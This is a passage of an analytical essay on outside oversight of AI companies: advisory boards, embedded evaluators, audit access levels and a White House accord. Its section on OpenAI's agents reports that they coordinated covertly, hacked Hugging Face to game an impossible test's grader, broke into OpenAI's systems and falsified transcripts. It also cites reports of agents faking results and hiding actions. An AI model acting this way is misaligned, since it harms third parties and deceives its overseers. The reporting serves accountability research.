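|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Advise on AI | No time to use any | Never tested | Closed it after objections to members | Within days |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Review the health unit | Budget for their own work | Yearly reports | Let them publish | When the unit moved into Google |
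| Axon's AI ethics board | Advise on policing technology | Products still at the planning stage | Public reports | Took some advice, then bypassed the board | Nine members resigned |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Advise on healthy use of ChatGPT | Briefings and regular meetings | None announced | Planned erotica despite objections, then shelved it | No end announced |
| Mathematicians' advisory group | Advise AI companies on mathematics | Confidential talks with OpenAI | Its own website | Took some advice, refused the main request | Still advising in October 2026 |

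### Axon's Taser drone

Axon's AI ethics board lasted about three years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members credit the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. As board members, they could also see what Axon was considering building and warn legislators and the public about it.

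In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, which police would use only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. It voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need, and they began a public report on the proposal.

On June 2, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras, with AI surveillance to trigger them. Fortune (2022) reported that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, argued that the only viable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun and that the country needed something better. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Smith not to go public without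 first consulting the board, which its operating principles required.

Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. (Reports of the board's size vary from 11 to 13.) If all 12 had voted on the trial, at least one of the nine had not opposed it, so the resignations were not only a protest by the drone's original opponents. The nine wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They left because Axon had rushed into a plan that relied on the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years, and had broken its commitment to consult them.

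Axon paused the project within days. According to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), the company said it had meant its announcement to start a conversation. The resignations probably contributed, but they were not the only pressure. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director for surveillance had sat on the board, also thanked the people who had objected on social media and described the plan as thwarted "for now".

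The caution was sensible because Axon could still resume the Taser drone project it had paused. By September 2023, The Markup reported, Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase did not in itself revive the Taser drone, but Axon was moving further into drones after most of its critics had left.

### Resignation as a sanction

Resignation works best as a threat. In the earlier invented example, a company expects to be $150 million better off by releasing a risky model. Suppose it would lose $200 million in business if its advisers resigned. If managers think there is a 50% chance of that, the expected loss is $100 million, so they will release the model. They will wait only if they put the chance above 75%.

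Advisers who stay after the company overrules them make their threat to resign less believable. Axon's members had stayed through earlier rejections, and Smith may have expected them to do so again. But members who resign over every disagreement would soon have no influence. Deciding when to resign would be easier if members announced in advance what they would not accept, as Meta's Oversight Board could have done.

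Board members can also carry out a threat to resign only once. When the nine left Axon, they gave up their early view of its products and their chance to argue for controls on the narrower trial. The public report they had just begun lost most of its likely authors. Axon set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council later that year, but Schuett and colleagues note that it gives feedback on only a limited number of products. After members resign, a company can pick more agreeable advisers for its next board.

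Staying, however, would have kept the members' names attached to a plan they opposed and shown other companies that breaking a promise to consult has no consequences. The nine gave up long-term influence for a large effect on one decision, which was reasonable given how large the plan was. A published dissent with a deadline for Axon's reply might have achieved a pause and kept the board, but Axon's sudden announcement left little time to try that.

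### OpenAI's council and erotica in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. The members study subjects such as mental health and child development, and OpenAI asked them to help define healthy interactions with AI. The company said it remained responsible for its own decisions.

Within hours of that announcement, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman had not warned employees and had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. He defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police". This defence has some merit, because adults can lawfully read erotica elsewhere and a company that forbids it is making a moral choice for them,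 but OpenAI also expected to profit from allowing it.

The council had held its first session the week before. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed it on the planned "adult mode", and every member reportedly opposed the plan. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to adult mode. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

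Data supported the fear about minors. OpenAI's age-detection system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that error rate across all these users, about 12 million could have had access.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying that it wanted to work on other products first and also citing internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI had also shut down its Sora video app that week, so it may have been cutting back on side projects in general. In September OpenAI was still studying the idea but had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT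 avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI has, for now, done what the council wanted, but this is weak evidence that the council persuaded it. The company kept to its plan after hearing the council's advice, and gave way after employees and investors had objected and the age checks had proved unreliable. The advice may have helped those other critics, because employees who oppose a product have a stronger case if the company's own experts unanimously agree with them.

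The public learned of the objection through the press. OpenAI had promised to share the results of the council's work, but it did not announce that the council had a right to publish independently. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a council of eight members, while OpenAI's page later listed six. A member who leaves an advisory board without explanation puts no pressure on the company, whatever the reason.

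### Mathematicians who set up their own group

In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. An internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and the company wanted advice on how to release the results. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine members, takes no payment and publishes its recommendations on its own website.

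Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that OpenAI had not contacted all nine, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides legal and technical support. Members can say what they like, subject to confidentiality requirements. These arrangements remove several of the pressures on a company's own panel, but the company still decides which confidential information to share.

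The group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on September 29, 2026, after more than 600 people had answered its survey. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts a week later. Anyone can compare the advice with the company's response, as described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

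| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Said it would continue |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring alternatives |
| Publish the model's name and the prompts | Published neither |
| Publish summaries of reasoning and the cost of computation | Published 10 summaries and estimates of computing use |
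| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempts, with roughly 4,000 problems posed |
| Have a computer check the proofs as far as possible | Published computer-checkable versions of many of them |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

OpenAI followed much of the advice about how to present its results but rejected the advice about which work to do. It may have planned some of the disclosures anyway. But outsiders can see from the public record exactly where the company stopped following its advisers, which they could not do with the well-being council because its briefings were private.

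The group's suggestion to add data linking each written proof to its computer-checked version also addressed a real problem. A week after the group made it, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two did not match in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the computer-checked proof is probably a valid solution, but a different one from the proof in the paper.

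On October 25 AGMAI advised companies against choosing in advance which mathematicians would receive results and present them to others, because this gives unequal access and lets a company benefit from the experts' reputations. According to smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, OpenAI announced the next day that chosen experts were examining new results in computer science and physics. One day was too short for OpenAI to rearrange the reviews, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would have followed the advice. OpenAI published its new mathematical proof directly, without a panel of chosen experts.

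### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for principles or boards that serve mainly as publicity. Respected advisers can make a company look supervised when it still decides everything itself. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its central request, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. In a comment on Hairer's essay, Jerome Buzzi argued that OpenAI could easily have hired academics to help it meet academic standards if it had cared about those standards.

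Hairer joined the group even though he expected companies to ignore it or use its words for publicity. He argues that mathematicians who refuse to say how a company should behave can hardly complain about its behaviour afterwards. Refusing would also let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. These are good reasons to give advice in public, but weaker reasons to join a panel whose advice the company can keep private.

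Among these cases, OpenAI's well-being council best supports the charge, because the company promoted its experts and then told them it would proceed with a product they all opposed. Axon's drone announcement also supports it. Axon's earlier decision to leave out facial recognition for police, which could have been a valuable feature, supports the reply that advisers can change products. But the evidence for their influence is the members' own account, and Axon may have had other reasons. DeepMind Health's yearly reports show that a company will sometimes let advisers publish, which is a smaller concession than changing a product. Google's council closed too soon to support either side. AGMAI supports both, since OpenAI changed how it released its results but kept producing them in private.

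The two views are also more compatible than they look, because a company that appoints prestigious advisers to improve its reputation risks damaging that reputation when they publicly disagree or leave. The nine resignations from Axon's board put pressure on the company because the board had helped its image. Advisers can use this concern for reputation only if they can speak without the company's permission, and only on decisions where the embarrassment would hurt the company more than giving up the product would.

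## Evaluators and auditors with access inside the company

Advisers usually know only what a company tells them. Third-party evaluators can gather evidence themselves, but only from what the company lets them access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often let evaluators only query a model, and gave them days rather than weeks. The evaluator Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

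Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their offices, on company equipment. Those with the most access see nearly as much as an employee does. These embedded evaluators cannot stop a release, but they can estimate its risk independently. Without them, an overseer who does have the power to stop a release would have to rely on the company's own estimate.

### From the contract to the published finding

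An evaluation with inside access usually goes through six stages, and the company can influence all of them.

1. The two sides agree on a scope, meaning the questions, models and dates that the evaluator may examine.
2. The company gives access to the model, and perhaps to code, training data, internal documents and staff.
3. The evaluator runs tests, reads the records and drafts its findings.
4. The company reads the draft, points out mistakes and may ask for time to fix a weakness before the public hears of it.
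5. The company may use a redaction right, which is a power to remove passages before publication.
6. The evaluator publishes what remains.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. It then wrote the public report, after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and notes that the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had faked results or tried to hide what they had done.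 The approval process evidently did not keep all embarrassing material out of the report.

A company that wants to hide something is less likely to be noticed if it limits what evaluators may test than if it redacts their report. Readers may learn that a passage was removed, but the report will contain no sign of a test that the contract ruled out.

When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The existing documents are the hardest of these to tailor to a review, because staff wrote them before it began. For a later review, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions, including how much they covered and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them. An outsider who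 has read the full report can tell the public whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a bad result.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with a model, what they learn about it and how long they have. The time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Evaluators with black-box access can only send the model questions and read what it writes. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine everything inside the model and fine-tune it, or train it further, to see what it can then do.

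The paper combines these into three access levels. The sample conclusions below are invented.

| Level | What evaluators get | A conclusion they could support | A conclusion they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | "The model helped with this attack when we asked" | "The model lacks the ability to help" |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | "The model failed our test because it couldn't do the task, and was not just refusing" | "Nobody could add the ability by retraining it" |
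| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | "We retrained the model for this attack and it still failed" | "The company will use the safeguards it described to us" |

Better access mainly helps evaluators avoid missing a dangerous ability. It can also prevent false alarms by giving them time to rerun a surprising test, so a company has a selfish reason to grant it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a model much more capable than the last, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They offer the levels partly to define the "appropriate" access that a European code of practice requires but doesn't explain.

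These levels describe access for testing a model. A model can pass every test at a company that ignores its own safety rules, and an AI system can do harm even when only the company's staff use it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit deserves. The conclusions here are again invented.

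| Level | Reliance on the company | A conclusion auditors could support | A conclusion they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy | "The model we received passed these tests" | "The company tests all its models this carefully" |
| AAL-2 | Less, with more internal information and a view of the whole company | "The records we saw match the company's account of its testing" | "We saw every relevant record" |
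| AAL-3 | Little | "We checked the main safety claims across the company ourselves" | "Nobody has skilfully deceived us" |
| AAL-4 | Least, with significant deception ruled out | "The company has not seriously misled us" | "The company's AI will never cause an accident" |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best that anyone was doing. They recommended it as a baseline for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. They also wanted an audit's conclusions to lapse when a key assumption stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model. This would happen often at companies that release several models a year. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and the evaluator Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the proposal,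 though that does not make its distinctions less useful.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a safety nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks in a hacking test that were unintentionally impossible. They were trying to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

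OpenAI first let the team in for two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two more two-day visits in August, first to answer questions about the data and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that the team could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten each night.

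The extra visits made the report more accurate. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the team thought it referred to a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. The Indian Express quotes Cotra as saying that the team's view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published report would probably have contained basic mistakes.

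The team had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Even if all three members had read transcripts for 12 hours on each of the six days, they would have had only ten minutes for each one. The team gave most of the reading to AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found the AI analysis "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, although only on a small scale.

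More time would have helped with all this, but OpenAI also limited the scope to the period from June 26 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers, or OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the later break-in was probably more important for understanding how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, and the outside team did not check it.

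OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The team's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they mention. This is fairly reassuring, because they had seen the removed material and received no fee.

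METR took no payment, but its team write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. In Gujarat, auditors who depended on their clients reported false readings. METR's candour suggests a much milder effect in its case, but banning payment clearly does not remove an evaluator's need for the company's goodwill.

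OpenAI chose to allow the inquiry, which, despite its limits, told the public a great deal that it could not have learned otherwise. METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Altman's promise and Anthropic's agreement

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and promised them access like an employee's.

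Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It called for every leading AI company to embed independent evaluators, and more than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the forum had written AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations in general. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement of "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and point out that neither AEF-1 nor the European code specifies which kind of access an evaluator needs in which circumstances. A company can therefore meet the AEF-1 requirement by choosing a narrow question and giving enough access to answer it. Requiring the access an employee has would be a stricter standard, because employees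 can follow a problem from one team to another.

OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on September 22. They include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Some delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use. It is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help attackers.

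Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

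Legal privilege may be the broadest of those categories. Companies often have lawyers lead the inquiry after a serious incident, and many of the documents it produces may then be privileged. If Anthropic began to rely on privilege, METR could at least say so.

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't send them away, whereas METR has no such backing and will need Anthropic's consent to continue. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents and will still leave some unread. Nobody knows in advance whether the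 unread ones matter. Six people who choose what to look at can still find more than a much larger team that sees only what the company has selected, but they can't vouch for what they haven't examined.

METR is also the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Findings about biological weapons are often dangerous to publish, which justifies caution but doesn't require a veto over the whole report.

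### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. These agreements differ from Anthropic's agreement and from one another.

| Agreement | People and time | Subject | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | No veto, narrow redactions |
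| OpenAI with Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what staff say |
| OpenAI with METR | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | None announced | Independent report, with redactions |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Researchers who can provide context | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
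| OpenAI with Goodfire | Researchers working at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish findings as the work proceeds |

The access is deeper than most earlier evaluators had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising to provide source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI will give METR access to its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

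OpenAI's four assessments are much narrower in scope than Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying similar questions. Thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Deep access to one training run can reveal more about a model than interviews can, but it reveals little about the company.

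*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit evaluator Transluce, gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce says its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning, but that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

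Its most restrictive term covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can test at least one of these models but can't publish any results about it, even results that contain no trade secrets. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so under this term the outside team couldn't have told the public anything about that model's role.

However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Since the committee has no clear right to commission its own tests, the unredacted report gives it evidence that it might not otherwise get. If the arrangement works, the committee would see findings withheld from the public, and OpenAI could extend it to the other evaluators.

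#### What employees tell an evaluator

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules about contact with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

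Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a team skipped a safety test because a launch was close, Apollo might confirm this from the test logs. If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a good auditor would look for a second source anyway. But when Apollo requests attestation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard. If only a few authorised employees could have known it, managers may work out who talked. An engineer who foresees this may keep quiet, and Apollo then won't know what to ask OpenAI to attest.

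OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but OpenAI is the first to judge whether its reasons for withholding are valid, and much unfavourable evidence about a model also contains intellectual property.

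#### Security and the critics

OpenAI says it wants to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and it has grounds for concern. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge between them, and METR has six people inside Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. An evaluator can also be easier to steal from than an AI company. On its list of updates, METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

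OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Transluce expects a longer and broader assessment early in 2027. OpenAI has also supported independent pre-release evaluations of its models since GPT-4.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company's reluctance to share these messages is understandable because they contain a lot of personal and commercial information, but staff are also likely to mention problems there before anyone documents them formally. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, whose comments appear in The Indian Express, points out that outside safety experts get access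 to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have valuable secrets.

Security justifies some of OpenAI's terms better than others. Requiring company devices, work on the premises and screening for security risks protects secrets, and Anthropic also uses company devices. Banning every result about internal models, or limiting who can talk to a short list of people, protects secrets but also shields the company from embarrassment. Anthropic has similar secrets and imposed fewer restrictions, though it may find that it was too lenient.

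These agreements do not fulfil Altman's September promise. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so it may still keep the promise, but it has not announced a date.

### Three dismissals

Outsiders learn some things through formal agreements and others from employees who know which document to request or which result looks odd. About two weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders or publicly criticised the industry's direction.

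Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher fired, had publicly backed a petition asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. All three suspected that OpenAI had punished them for their safety work.

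OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company wrote on X that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and described a breach of trust (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Thezvi adds in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that, according to the company, the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not publish details, possibly for legal reasons.

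Both accounts could be partly true. A company can find a real breach by someone it already wanted to remove, and might have overlooked the same breach by someone else. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it as a pretext.

Colleagues who remain have the same difficulty and more at stake. If the person whose job was to talk to METR could lose that job over how he did it, an engineer with a worrying test result will hesitate to mention it to an evaluator. The three warned of this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and asked the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

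The list of authorised employees in Apollo's agreement keeps evaluators away from everyone else, but it gives the people on it permission to talk, which they can point to later. Written protection for good-faith conversations would help more, especially if it covered people who approached an evaluator themselves. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues more broadly that the firings expose the risks of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers in the industry and is hardly neutral, but anyone who relies on inside evaluators has to answer this argument.

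### The White House Accord

The US government's main policy depends heavily on the companies. On September 29, 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its embedded assessments.

The accord's checks form four layers, each meant to catch what the one before it missed. The first is the company's internal controls, the procedures that staff have to follow when they train, test or use a model. The second is an internal safety team, the third is an outside auditor, and the fourth is a committee of the company's directors, to which the auditor reports. A team that skips a required test might get past its own manager but still be caught by the internal safety team. If the safety team is under pressure to sign off, the auditor can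 tell the directors.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 3, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors should check. Starting early gives auditors the time they need to learn how a company works, and their first findings could improve the standards. But it also lets a company agree on a narrow scope while there is no common standard to compare it with. And because the accord does not define independence, a company could choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did.

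Reporting through all four layers also ends inside the company. Directors who receive a bad report can order changes or replace managers, which METR cannot do. But they have the same conflict of interest as the company and may own its shares. If the auditor's findings go only to them, the public will have to infer from the company's behaviour whether they acted. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can tell the public what it finds but cannot make the directors act on it. Having both arrangements would make it harder for a company to escape accountability than having only one.

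OpenAI's current assessments are unlikely to satisfy the accord by themselves, because it calls for an outside view of safety practices and the four pilots mainly cover models, tests and monitoring. The accord carries no legal penalty for falling short, though some state audit laws do.

### Small evaluators and their ties to the companies

Even companies that want thorough audits have few organisations to choose from. METR, the most prominent, works inside Anthropic while also assessing OpenAI. The nonprofit refuses payment from the developers it assesses, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR estimates that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace.

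A company has less influence over evaluators when it gives them free computing power than when it pays them a fee, because they can't use computing power to cover their other expenses. But they still need it to do the work. An evaluator with $400,000 of its own for a similar inquiry could decide how many experiments to run without asking anyone.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The technology site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might want to buy the company later. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer,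 and independence matters less for that purpose, but it is a weaker source of reassurance for the public.

The other ties are mostly personal and professional. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI. Transluce, which founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, will use the forum's standard to describe the terms it accepted from OpenAI. These ties do not show that anyone's judgement is biased. The field is small, and people who understand a model well enough to audit it have usually worked with someone who built it.

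Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules address conflicts over money and jobs better than they address the worry in METR's footnote that a harsh report might prevent the next inquiry, since an evaluator with no financial interest would have the same worry.

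Evaluators also have some leverage because there are few of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced their work with METR, and if METR stopped working with either company and explained why, that company would struggle to find a replacement with the same standing. METR could use this to insist on better terms, but it would risk losing the access that makes its reports useful.

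## Public consultation on how AI systems should behave

Measurement can't settle some questions about how AI systems should behave, such as whether a chatbot should write erotica or argue for a political party. Since 2023, AI companies have put some of these questions to members of the public, usually about a thousand people at a time. Participants give their views, but the company decides whether and how to act on them.

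In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who works at IBM, argues that consulting the public about AI would bring the technology closer to what society expects, ease anxiety and boost adoption. Many Americans are anxious about AI, and their trust in both the federal government and technology executives has collapsed. Companies would benefit from calmer customers and faster adoption even if the consultation changed nothing about their products, so it matters who controls the process.

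### Five steps and a company's interest in each

1. Someone frames the question. A company can ask how a product should behave and leave out whether it should launch the product at all.
2. Someone decides whom to invite. A company that invites its own users will hear from people who already like the product enough to use it.
3. Participants learn about the subject and give their views. The examples and experts they see will influence what they say.
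4. Someone combines the views into a result. Two ways of counting can pick different winners from the same votes.
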